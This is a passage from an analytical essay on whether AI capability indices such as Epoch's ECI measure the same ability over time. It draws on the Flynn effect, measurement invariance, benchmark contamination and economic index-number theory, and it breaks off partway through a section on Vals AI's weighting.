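We can't tell the two cases apart from the total, or from a factor analysis of each generation. Adding 6 points to everybody's puzzle score changes no correlation, so the loadings stay the same. Only the intercept for puzzles changes, from 10 to 16. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, explain why researchers must test the intercepts as well as the loadings to establish invariance, and note that many people believed equal loadings were enough.

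The test fits one set of loadings and intercepts to both generations and lets only their abilities differ. If only ability rose, the gains should be in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, like the loadings. Gains of 0, 0 and 6 don't fit any rise in ability, so the test rejects invariance.

However, it can't distinguish better test-taking habits from a rise in ability if those habits happen to add 3, 2 and 1 points.

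More guessing could realistically change an intercept. On a multiple-choice test with six options, someone who guesses on twelve questions instead of leaving them blank gains two points on average. Pietschnig and Voracek cite strong evidence that more guessing contributed to the gains on both fluid and crystallized tests. Guessing can't explain all of the gains, because scores were already rising before tests that invite guessing became common.

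### What happened when researchers tested invariance?

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied the test to five data sets in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004). Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. For the other two, they reanalysed published results from Estonia and Denmark.

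On some but not all subtests, people from different generations with the same estimated abilities had different expected scores, so the tests were not invariant across generations. Changes in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure therefore can't explain the whole pattern of gains.

Those abilities may still have risen. Suppose the gains in the invented example had been 3, 2 and 7 points. The simplest explanation would be that ability rose by 1 unit and puzzle practice added 6 points to the third gain. The test would still reject invariance for the battery as a whole, even though half the total gain came from ability. To separate the two parts, researchers have to assume that at least some subtests are unbiased.

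More recent scores on Raven's matrices, from four samples in German-speaking countries between 2001 and 2024, were measurement-invariant. Scores stagnated between 2001 and 2011 and rose afterwards. The invariance makes this rise easier to interpret as a gain in reasoning, at least of the kind that Raven's matrices test.

### Did the most general subtests gain the most?

Another approach is the method of correlated vectors. The psychologist Arthur Jensen devised it to test the disputed hypothesis that average IQ differences between Black and white Americans reflect differences in general intelligence, or g. To apply it to the Flynn effect, researchers correlate the subtests' loadings on g with the gains on those subtests, measured in standard deviations. If only general intelligence had risen, the gains would be proportional to the loadings, and the correlation would be 1.

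*Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) combined eleven such correlations from five papers, covering 16,663 people. After corrections for statistical errors, the correlation was −0.38, meaning that the subtests most closely tied to the general factor tended to gain slightly less than the others.

The result is good evidence that something other than general intelligence rose. It is much weaker evidence that general intelligence stayed the same, because gains in specific skills can produce a negative correlation by themselves. In this invented example, general intelligence rises by 10 IQ points, and scores on two subtests also rise for unrelated reasons.

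| Subtest | Loading | Gain from general intelligence | Gain from specific skills | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Repeating digits | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The correlation between the loadings on general intelligence and the total gains is −0.38, the same as in the meta-analysis, even though general intelligence produced 26 of the 40 points gained.

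The method can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Two failures of Spearman's hypothesis* (Dolan, Roorda and Wicherts, 2004) reanalysed two comparisons of ethnic groups, in the Netherlands and South Africa, in which Jensen's method had seemed to show a difference in general intelligence. A direct test rejected measurement invariance, so the researchers couldn't attribute the score gaps to general intelligence.

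The answer depends on how researchers estimate the loadings, too. Pietschnig and Voracek also conclude that gains were larger on tests less closely tied to general intelligence, but they assumed that crystallized tests have the strongest tie and fluid tests the weakest, rather than using a separate loading for each test. Many psychologists have regarded Raven's matrices, a fluid test with some of the largest gains, as one of the best single measures of general intelligence. For anyone who shares that view, the same gains would support the opposite conclusion.

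Individual studies also conflict. In *Overview of the Flynn effect*, Williams (2013) finds that some researchers have reported gains in general intelligence, but more have found none.

### What rose, and why?

Armstrong and Woodley (2014) argue that general intelligence didn't rise. They compare the Flynn effect to the improvement people show when they retake a test, and cite the negative correlation and the failure of invariance. The negative correlation is the stronger support, since invariance can fail even when general intelligence rises. Their view resolves the paradox, because the people of 1900 could have had normal intelligence and lacked only familiarity with certain kinds of problem.

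But an improvement can be real without being general. Flynn later took this position, arguing that schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and reason about abstract cases. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, an American in 1900 might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks today is that both are mammals. If modern people also classify more readily outside the test, they have gained a useful skill, even though their arithmetic barely improved.

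The two positions differ most on how far the skills transfer. Practice that helps only with pattern puzzles wouldn't matter much, whereas a habit of abstract reasoning might help with science or law. Researchers can't settle this from the subtest gains and would need evidence from outside the tests.

A third account, from William Dickens and Flynn in 2001, is mainly about causes and is compatible with either view of what rose. Genes can't change fast enough to explain a 20-point rise in 30 years, so the cause must be mostly environmental. But twin studies had attributed as much as 75% of the variation in adult IQ to genes, which seemed to make environmental effects too small to explain the rise.

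If the environment accounts for the other 25% of the variance, one standard deviation of environmental quality corresponds to half of 15 IQ points, or 7.5. A 20-point gain would then require the environment to improve by 2.7 standard deviations. The average Dutch man of 1982 would have needed a better environment than 99.6% of the men of 1952 had.

Dickens and Flynn resolved this with a feedback loop. A child with a slight natural advantage at basketball enjoys it more, practises more, gets better coaching and ends up far ahead. Twin studies count the whole difference as genetic, although practice and coaching produced most of it. When something improves the skills of a whole population, people also improve one another's skills. If each point gained improves the environment enough to add another 0.8 points, an initial gain of 4 points eventually becomes 20 (4 / (1 − 0.8)).

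This multiplier is hard to measure, so the model shows that environmental changes could have produced the gains but not which ones did. Pietschnig and Voracek think social multipliers and economic growth help explain why some domains gained more than others. They also find that better schooling probably contributed but can't account for the large gains in fluid scores.

### Falling scores

In some countries the trend later reversed. *The negative Flynn Effect* (Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn, 2016) reviewed the evidence and found nine studies reporting declines, across seven countries.

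Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied one of these declines in 2018, using test scores from Norwegian military conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose, then fell among men born after the mid-1970s. One proposed explanation was that families with lower scores were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers, and found that the rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families. Differences in how many children families had can't produce a trend among brothers, so both the rise and the fall probably had environmental causes.

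Later results don't point to a general decline. In German-speaking countries, for example, scores on Raven's matrices have recently risen. A broader comparison from the same region, covering 12 tests between 1996 and 2018, found inconsistent changes, with gains in general knowledge and some other abilities but not in all.

A fall in scores needs the same checks as a rise. For instance, a vocabulary test gets harder as its words go out of use, so scores can drop without any loss of ability.

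### Differences between people and change over time

The general factor describes how people of the same generation differ, and whatever explains those differences does not necessarily explain changes between generations. For example, genes account for most of the differences in height between adults in a rich country, but much of the increase in average height over the past century came from better nutrition.

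To correlate two sets of scores, we first subtract each set's average. A factor analysis of people tested in one year therefore can't show whether the averages will rise, or which will rise fastest. For example, vocabulary and pattern puzzle scores can correlate at 0.8 in every generation while the average puzzle score rises by 20 points and the average vocabulary score stays the same.

So the Flynn effect doesn't refute the general factor, even though that factor doesn't explain it. Graham (2001) cautions that the effect shows how hard it is to compare scores over time, but is little evidence of how valid a test is within one period. An IQ test could be good for comparing two pupils in the same class but bad for comparing either of them with their grandparents.

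So a strong general factor among AI models released in the same month doesn't prove that one yearly growth rate describes every ability. Pooling models from several years doesn't prove it either, because abilities can improve together at different rates. Scores on fluid and crystallized tests both rose for most of the twentieth century, one about twice as fast as the other.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

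People born in 1900 and 2000 had essentially the same kind of brain, but AI developers change the design of their models, so a new model can have an ability that its predecessor lacked altogether. For example, GPT-5 could process audio in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, while GPT-4 couldn't. Even configural invariance, which requires only that the same subtests depend on the same abilities, may therefore fail between generations of AI models.

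The paradox is also much weaker for AI. Flynn had strong evidence from outside the tests that people in 1900 weren't severely impaired. Nobody has similar evidence that GPT-4 was as capable as the models of 2026, which can do long programming jobs that GPT-4 couldn't. If AI benchmarks fail a test of invariance, we have probably misjudged the size of the improvement rather than imagined most of it.

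The Flynn effect is a change in the average of a whole population, whereas AI growth rates usually track record-setting models. The two can differ, as in the Spanish results, where the average child gained nearly 10 points while the best hardly improved. AI also has no natural equivalent of a representative sample. A psychologist can test thousands of people born in the same year, but Krakauer had only a handful of models from each period, far too few for a reliable test of intercepts.

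AI researchers do have one advantage over IQ researchers. If they have kept the weights of a model from 2023, they can run it on a benchmark written in 2026, whereas nobody can give a modern test to the schoolchildren of 1932.

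## Does a rising index measure the same ability from year to year?

When Epoch AI began running its own tests, it used two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, which has competition math problems. As models approached full marks on MATH Level 5, Epoch added the harder OTIS Mock AIME, and it has since added FrontierMath. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch had started tracking another 13 benchmarks, seven of which feed into the ECI.

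An index needs new benchmarks as its older ones saturate, but each addition can change what the index measures. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. The last two criteria favour whatever developers are working on at the time, since a benchmark usually becomes popular when developers want to show progress on it. The set of benchmarks can therefore drift towards the strengths of the newest models even if nobody cheats.

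The index also depends on how many similar benchmarks it includes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions would be the same. Five small tests of mathematical reasoning therefore affect the index more than one large test made of the same questions.

### Two steady abilities and an index that speeds up

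Suppose AI models gain 5 units of knowledge and 15 units of reasoning every year. In 2022 and 2023, all the benchmarks test knowledge. In 2024, half of them test reasoning. By 2025, the knowledge benchmarks have saturated and dropped out, leaving only reasoning benchmarks.

| Year | Gain in knowledge | Gain in reasoning | Share of benchmarks testing reasoning | Gain in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
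| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 0% | 5 |
| 2023 | 5 | 15 | 0% | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 | 50% | 10 |
| 2025 | 5 | 15 | 100% | 15 |

The index's growth rate triples, although neither ability has sped up. The rates of 5 and 15 are both correct, but it is a mistake to compare them as if they described the same ability.

This table uses a plain average. The ECI also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which can account for a difference in speed. Whether it does so here depends on which models took both kinds of test.

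Suppose the models that took both were a large and a small model from the same year, and the large one was 10 units ahead in both knowledge and reasoning. The fit would then treat a unit of reasoning as equal to a unit of knowledge, and the index would show the whole threefold speed-up.

Now suppose they were two models released a year apart. The newer one is 5 units ahead in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. The fit has only one capability score per model, so it represents both as the same gain and gives the reasoning benchmarks three times the slope. The index then keeps rising by 5 a year.

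Because real data contain both kinds of comparison, we should expect some false acceleration in the index and steeper slopes on the newer benchmarks if the battery shifts towards a faster-growing ability.

### The break of April 2024

The best test case is the apparent acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record on the ECI. It fitted two straight lines joined at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chose the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it.

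A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two using AIC and BIC, statistics that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the record-setters 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The size of the change is less certain, with a 90% interval for the speed-up of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch didn't test the bent line against a smooth exponential curve.

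The Rosetta Stone paper found nearly the same result using largely the same scores. On its own scale, the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, again with a break in April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase is just below the twofold threshold the paper set for declaring an acceleration.

The paper also tested its method on simulated data in which progress never sped up. The method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. A detected acceleration is therefore a reason to look further, as the paper recommends. Each simulated model had only a single capability, so the simulations can't show how often a shift between abilities would look like an acceleration.

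### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Their release came five months after the estimated break and after the latest date in the estimate's interval.

The early date may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI later found such a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, so a fit that forces them to meet would tend to put the break months before the jump.

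Something else may have changed as well. In the same data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set the next record in February 2024 with 126.5. A year later GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model either, scored 137.6. Record-setting models without reasoning thus gained 0.3 points in the first period and 11.1 in the second. GPT-4's score is very uncertain (the 90% interval is 121 to 130), so the difference could be noise. If it isn't, either ordinary training also improved faster in 2024, or the same improvement in ability adds more points above about 127.

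Other measures give some support for a real acceleration. METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks sped up along with the ECI, though WeirdML didn't. Epoch AI reached the same conclusions after adjusting for how often companies release models, since frequent releases can look like fast progress. But several accelerating curves fitted about equally well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. It also warned that the three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, and that abilities that are harder to check automatically may not have sped up.

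METR's trend has had a similar test. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a few thousand trials, each with a random fifth of the data points removed. A line with a bend still fitted clearly better than a straight line, though METR's method may have produced the bend, according to the post. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses the ECI as a sanity check on METR's faster trend, but the check is only useful if the two measures don't share the same flaw.

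### The rival explanation

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, areas where these models are strong. Lewis argues that if these benchmarks came to make up more of the index, it would have risen faster even without any change in the underlying pace.

Lewis looked for traces of this in the ECI's slopes. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones. Epoch's fit at the time included a mild penalty that pulled slopes towards zero. Without it, the newer benchmarks were about twice as sharp as the older ones.

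For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. If the fit wrongly gave that benchmark a slope 1.5 times lower, 0.14, the same rise would count as 20 points. But the ECI's fit did give the newer benchmarks steeper slopes, so it has already corrected for at least part of the difference. The factor of 1.5 is therefore good evidence that the measuring instrument changed, but not a reliable measure of how far the index is off.

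Lewis also finds that the other measures roughly fit this explanation. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, and it shows no acceleration. Old and new models take the same test, so a change in the mix of tests can't affect the trend. In the maths index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and it discriminates between models 30% to 40% less sharply than the other benchmarks. The acceleration in that index looks smaller than the ECI's, although Lewis admits this may be wishful thinking.

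METR gives old and new models the same tasks, so benchmark replacement can't explain the acceleration it found. Lewis points instead to a difference between the short and long tasks. Roughly the shortest quarter are single software actions, while most of the others require many actions in a row. Suppose a job takes ten actions. A model that gets each one right 95% of the time will finish the job 60% of the time, and one that gets each right 98% of the time will finish it 82% of the time, so a 3-point difference on short tasks becomes a 22-point difference on long ones.

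Models that improved steadily would then progress slowly through the short tasks and faster through the long ones. Unlike the ECI's method, METR's can't correct for this, because it fits one slope to all of a model's results, on short and long tasks alike. Lewis notes that METR's original study found a steeper trend when it used only the longer tasks.

However, Nguyen and Fithian find that extra task length adds little difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models' time horizons rose from about 5 minutes to 30 minutes between March 2023 and October 2024, the slower period. If horizons were unusually easy to extend in that range, real progress in those months was even slower than the horizons suggest, and the later acceleration was larger.

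Lewis calls the case far from conclusive and gives several reasons:

- The same slopes would appear if the newer benchmarks just happened to be sharper and the fit had measured capability correctly.
- Old benchmarks might only seem less sharp, because most of the models tested are recent and score near the maximum on them.
- Comparing plain averages before and after January 2024 is crude, and Lewis had to look up some of the release dates.

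Jean-Stanislas Denain, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, commented on a draft of the essay, though Lewis says such help doesn't imply agreement.

Some of the jump in September 2024 is probably real. o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, while the best model without reasoning scored 132.7. The two models are days apart, so replacing benchmarks over the years can't have created this gap, although a set of benchmarks with many reasoning tests could have widened it. Whether the yearly rate doubled is less clear. The evidence comes mainly from maths and programming, and WeirdML, one of Epoch's four measures, doesn't show a doubling.

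### Leaked questions

Scores can also rise without an equal gain in ability when a model's training data include the test questions. Researchers call this contamination. It's hard to avoid when benchmarks and discussions of them are on the public web, which developers use for training.

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked and a model has memorised all their answers. The effect on the implied ECI depends on how good the model is. The table assumes a slope of 0.21.

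| Score on unseen questions | Score on the whole benchmark | Extra ECI points implied |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 92% | 1.2 |

If the same benchmark questions leak to every model, weak models' scores rise most, because strong models would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. So if every model had memorised the same fifth of the questions, progress on the benchmark would look slower than it was. Contamination exaggerates growth when newer models have memorised enough more of the questions than older ones to outweigh this effect. That is plausible for any single benchmark, since its questions have had longer to spread by the time newer models are trained. Replacing old benchmarks with unseen ones helps counter this, but it also risks changing which ability the index measures.

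### Tuning towards known benchmarks

Developers can also raise a score without seeing the questions, for instance by training a model on thousands of similar problems in the same format, and they can publish only their best results. Epoch reduces the effect of selective publication by running many tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

The Rosetta Stone paper (2025) tried to measure both effects together. It counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a score on it. It then compared models' estimated capability on nine optimized-for benchmarks with their estimated capability on ten others, all from 2024 onwards.

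Models came out 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. This is about 3 ECI points, or two months of progress at the rate since April 2024. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the true effect could be zero.

Even if the whole advantage had appeared after the break, removing it would lower the later rate only from 0.69 to about 0.61 units a year, still 1.7 times the earlier rate. This kind of tuning therefore can't explain most of the acceleration. But the comparison can't detect anything that raises both groups equally. If developers train heavily on maths, scores will also rise on maths benchmarks that no developer has mentioned. That rise would reflect a real improvement in maths, and would mislead only readers who took it for an improvement in every ability.

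### Holding the benchmarks fixed

The most direct way to check whether the index measures the same ability from year to year is to refit it on a fixed set of benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper did something similar by dropping benchmarks at random, 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the overall rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But each random subset has roughly the same mix as the full set, in which reasoning tests replace older tests in 2024. If that change created a false acceleration, the subsets would show it too.

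Fitting the index twice, once with benchmarks from before 2024 and once with later ones, would be more informative. Both fits would use models from the whole period. In the invented example, the index would rise 5 units a year on the knowledge benchmarks and 15 units a year on the reasoning benchmarks, so both lines would be straight. If AI progress had sped up in all abilities, both lines should get steeper.

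Lewis decided against refitting on earlier or later benchmarks alone, because the scores are already sparse and extra noise could hide a real bend in the trend. Saturation makes such refitting harder still, since recent models get nearly full marks on the old tests and old models get almost nothing on the new ones. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it planned to let users choose subsets of benchmarks, which would at least make such comparisons easy to try.

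### Giving old and new models the same fresh tasks

Researchers can also give the same new questions to models from several years. No model can have memorised them. Outsiders can do this most easily with open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy.

Suppose an old model scores 40% on a public benchmark and 40% on a fresh set written to match it, which suggests that the two sets are equally hard. A new model scores 80% on the public set but 65% on the fresh one. The odds of a correct answer have risen 6-fold on the public set, from 2:3 to 4:1, but only 2.8-fold on the fresh set. On the ECI's logarithmic scale, 43% of the apparent gain on the public set does not carry over to the fresh one.

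Fresh questions remove the effect of leaks, but the result still depends on which questions are chosen. A test made up only of maths problems will measure progress only in maths. The questions also have to range from very easy to very hard, or the oldest models will all score zero.

### Looking for drift

An easier check uses existing scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for models from every year. Analysts could instead estimate these numbers separately for older and newer models, keeping enough benchmarks in common to link the two scales. Psychologists test for the same property, called measurement invariance, when they compare generations of people.

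Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 140 for models from 2023 and 2024. For models from 2025 and 2026, one is still at 140 and the other has fallen to 134. The second benchmark is 6 points easier for the newer models than their other results predict, so it no longer measures the same thing. The cause could be leaked questions, tuning or a real improvement in one skill. If the newer models lose the advantage on a version with new questions, a leak is the most likely cause.

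This check can detect a benchmark that drifts relative to the others, but not drift that they all share. If leaked questions made every benchmark 6 points easier for newer models, the fit would show 6 points of extra capability. To rule that out, researchers need at least a few benchmarks whose questions have stayed private.

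## What does the index number problem in economics show?

Even if every benchmark measured the same ability from year to year, an index maker would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. When abilities improve at different speeds, the growth rate depends on those weights. Economists face the same difficulty when an economy produces slightly more haircuts than last year and far more computers. The index number problem is how to combine many changes in prices and quantities into one change in the price level and one in the quantity level. According to teaching material from UN SIAP, a United Nations training institute for statisticians, there is no unique way to do this.

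### Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher

Suppose an AI company sells solved maths problems and working computer programs. In the first year it sells one unit of each, at $50 a unit. In the second year it sells eight units of maths at $6.25 and two units of coding at $25. Customers spend $50 on each product in both years, so the company's income hasn't changed, but it clearly produces more. Three standard formulas measure how much more:

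Laspeyres = new quantities at old prices / old quantities at old prices

Paasche = new quantities at new prices / old quantities at new prices

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

At the old prices, the new output is worth 8 × 50 + 2 × 50 = $500 and the old output $100, so the Laspeyres index is 5. At the new prices, the new output is worth $100 and the old output 6.25 + 25 = $31.25, so the Paasche index is 3.2. The Fisher index is √(5 × 3.2) = 4.

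Output therefore doubles every 5.2, 7.2 or 6 months, depending on the formula, even though we know every price and quantity exactly. The formulas disagree because maths has become cheaper relative to coding, so the new prices give less weight to maths, the product that grew most.

Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, regards the Laspeyres and Paasche indices as equally important and makes a strong case for the Fisher index as their average. One reason is that the Fisher index gives consistent answers in both directions. If it shows output growing fourfold from the first year to the second, it also shows output shrinking to a quarter when the comparison is reversed. The Laspeyres index shows fivefold growth forwards, but backwards it shows a fall to 1/3.2 rather than to a fifth.

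The weights can matter more than the formula. In this table, maths output still grows eightfold and coding output twofold, but the share of spending on maths varies.

| Share of spending on maths, both years | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

### When the problem disappears

If maths and coding output both grew fourfold, every index formula would give a growth factor of 4, whatever the weights. A single growth rate would then be true of both products.

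Another solution depends on what buyers want. Suppose buyers get a total benefit of √(maths × coding) from the two products. They would always spend half their money on each, as in the example. Their benefit would rise from √(1 × 1) = 1 to √(8 × 2) = 4, which is exactly the increase the Fisher index gives.

In *Exact and superlative index numbers* (1976), Diewert proved that the Fisher index gives the true growth in benefit for a family of formulas relating what people buy to how much they benefit, as long as buyers get the most they can for their money. The family is flexible enough to approximate any smooth formula of this type near a given point. Economists call an index with this property superlative, and they can use one without finding out which formula in the family describes the buyers.

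Another superlative index, the Törnqvist, averages the logarithms of the growth factors, weighted by each product's average share of spending. Superlative indices usually have similar values. If maths has 80% of spending, the Törnqvist index is 6.1 and the Fisher index is 5.8, while the Laspeyres index is 6.8 and the Paasche index is 5.

All of this requires homotheticity, which in its simplest form means that doubling every quantity doubles the total benefit. Diewert's *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (2021) shows that total spending then splits into a price level and a quantity level, and that inflation is the same whatever a household's standard of living. But homotheticity also implies that people divide their spending in the same proportions when they get richer, which is false. Samuelson and Swamy's *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974) calls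 homotheticity the "Santa Claus hypothesis".

For example, suppose food prices double while electronics prices halve. A poor household that spends 80% of its money on food and the rest on electronics would pay 70% more for its usual purchases. A rich household that spends 20% on food and the rest on electronics would pay 20% less. No formula can give one inflation rate that is right for both.

In principle, economists could estimate how spending changes with income and calculate the true index for each standard of living. Oulton points out in *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity* that a direct estimate is impossible in practice, because actual price indices have hundreds of components, which leaves more unknowns than observations. Oulton proposes an algorithm for such cases.

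AI users' preferences probably aren't homothetic either. Someone who uses a weak model to draft emails may use a strong one to design experiments. In that case, the weights that suit the models of 2023 don't suit those of 2026, and the growth rate between them depends on which year's uses set the weights.

### Computers and chained indices

Until 1996, the US government measured real growth by valuing every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Steindel's *Chain-weighting* attributes much of the resulting upward bias in the growth figures to the steep fall in computer prices. New, cheaper computers were counted at the old, high prices, so the fastest-growing product got more and more weight.

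We can see the effect if the company in the example grows at the same speed for two more years. Every year, maths output rises eightfold and coding output doubles, while half of spending still goes to each.

| Growth in total output | At first-year prices | At final-year prices | Chained Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 to year 2 | 5.0-fold | 2.1-fold | 4-fold |
| Year 2 to year 3 | 6.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 4-fold |
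| Year 3 to year 4 | 7.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 4-fold |

With either set of fixed prices, total growth seems to speed up even though neither product's growth does, because the faster-growing product makes up more of the total each year. Changing the base year also lowers the measured growth in the first year from fivefold to 2.1-fold. Averaging AI time horizons in hours across several domains would create the same false acceleration, because the domain with the fastest-growing horizon would eventually dominate the average.

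The last column avoids this by chaining, which means comparing only neighbouring years, using the prices of those two years, and multiplying the results (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). Landefeld and Parker explain in *BEA’s Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* that the US statisticians adopted chained Fisher indices because these allow for changes in relative prices and in the make-up of output. The IMF also recommends updating the weights every year, partly because this avoids large revisions to past growth.

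Shorter links also bring the formulas closer together. If the first year's growth happened in twelve equal monthly steps, a chained Laspeyres index would show 4.1-fold growth instead of 5-fold, and a chained Paasche index would show 3.9-fold growth instead of 3.2-fold.

But chaining can introduce an error of its own. Suppose a shop normally sells 10 bottles of juice and 10 loaves of bread a week, at $2 each. In the second week it halves the price of juice, and customers buy 40 bottles. In the third week the price is back to $2, but customers still have juice at home and buy only 2 bottles. In the fourth week everything returns to normal. The first and fourth weeks are identical, yet a chained Fisher quantity index rises by 10.6% between them.

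This gap between the chained result and the direct comparison is called chain drift. In *Chain Drift in Leading Superlative indexes*, Ehemman finds that the Törnqvist index drifts less than the Fisher index, though the Törnqvist still shows growth of 10.2% in this example. Drift is mainly a problem when prices and quantities bounce up and down, and less so when they move steadily in one direction, as computer prices did.

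### New products and better ones

A product that didn't exist in the first year has no first-year price, so the formulas can't include it. Economists can substitute a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product. If a new gadget sells for $100 and its reservation price was $400, its arrival counts as a 75% price cut.

Leaving new products out of a price index can have a large effect on its growth rate. The economist Jerry Hausman calculated in 1999 that the official US price index for telecommunications had risen about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast, because it was slow to include mobile phones.

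Computers raised the related problem of quality. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, its price has in some sense fallen. One method, called hedonic adjustment, uses market prices to estimate by how much. Suppose fast computers sell for 60% more than slow ones in the same shop. A statistician can then count one fast computer as 1.6 slow ones, which makes the fall in price 37.5%. The index doesn't count the doubling of speed as a doubling of output, because buyers don't value it that highly.

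Korinek and McKelvey (2026) apply these ideas to AI in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They sort models into tiers by performance and track the lowest price in each tier for a given amount of text. A chained Fisher index of these prices fell by about 97% a year, or by 94% (16-fold) after adjusting for models writing longer answers than they used to. Spending on AI computing in the United States grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the quantity of AI output for users grew roughly 39-fold a year (2.4 × 16).

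Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which subtracts inputs such as electricity and adds investment in new models. It was $251 billion in 2025, but $31 trillion when measured in 2023 prices, which is more than the whole US economy produced in 2023. Hardly anybody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the larger figure doesn't mean that AI was worth $31 trillion to anyone. When relative prices change this much, the growth rate doesn't measure growth in benefit.

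The method also depends on benchmarks, because their scores define the tiers. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after its launch, when it has an earlier price to compare with. The index therefore counts cheaper access to existing abilities, but not the value of doing something that no earlier model could do.

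### Why economists still use these indices

Diewert admits that households don't always get the most for their money and that the resulting measures are imperfect, but notes that economists and policy makers still value them. One reason is that most economies change slowly. If maths and coding output had grown by 8% and 2%, instead of eightfold and twofold, the Laspeyres index would show growth of 5.0% and the Paasche index 4.9%, a difference too small to matter for most decisions.

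Market prices are also a good source of weights, because the statistician doesn't have to decide what matters. If customers buy programs at $25 each and maths solutions at $6.25 each, we can infer that one more program is worth about four more solutions to them.

Prices also keep the choice of units from affecting the result. If the company starts selling maths solutions in packs of ten, the quantity falls to a tenth and the price rises tenfold, so the value stays the same. Diewert lists this invariance to units among the standard tests for a quantity index.

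A clear purpose can settle some of the remaining choices. For instance, a government that wants pensions to keep up with prices should base its price index on what pensioners buy, not on what students buy.

### Weights without prices

People don't buy points on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, so an AI index can't weight benchmarks by spending. The simplest choice is to weight all benchmarks equally, which favours domains with many benchmarks.

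Another choice is to weight benchmarks by their statistical loadings, which are higher for benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the rest of the battery. These weights are sensible for estimating a general factor, but they don't depend on how useful a task is. When Zhu adjusted for release dates and extracted three factors, all four benchmarks of paid work loaded most heavily on a factor for agentic work, separate from the factors for academic knowledge and hard reasoning. Adding many academic tests would therefore lower the weight of the work benchmarks, however much employers pay for the work.

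An index maker can also simply choose the weights. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) does this for benchmark scores in seven domains. Its capability index rises from 0.520 in 2022 to 0.741 in 2024, which the paper describes as an improvement of about 21% a year. The 21% is half of the two-year rise, and the compound rate is 19% a year. At either rate, the index would pass its maximum of 1 by the end of 2026.

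The choice of index often makes little difference to how models rank. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with several other measures across 20 models. The rank correlations range from 0.75, for ratings based on people's preferences between chatbots, to 0.97, for GPQA Diamond and for a coding index. But two indices can rank every model in the same order and still rise at very different speeds.

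### The same scores under two weightings

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) covers finance, coding, legal and tax work, and weights each by the size of the matching sector of the US economy (8.0% of GDP for finance, 5.6% for coding, 1.2% for legal work and 0.5% for tax). It publishes enough detail for anyone to try other weights. The table compares the original index with a version that gives the four sectors equal weight.

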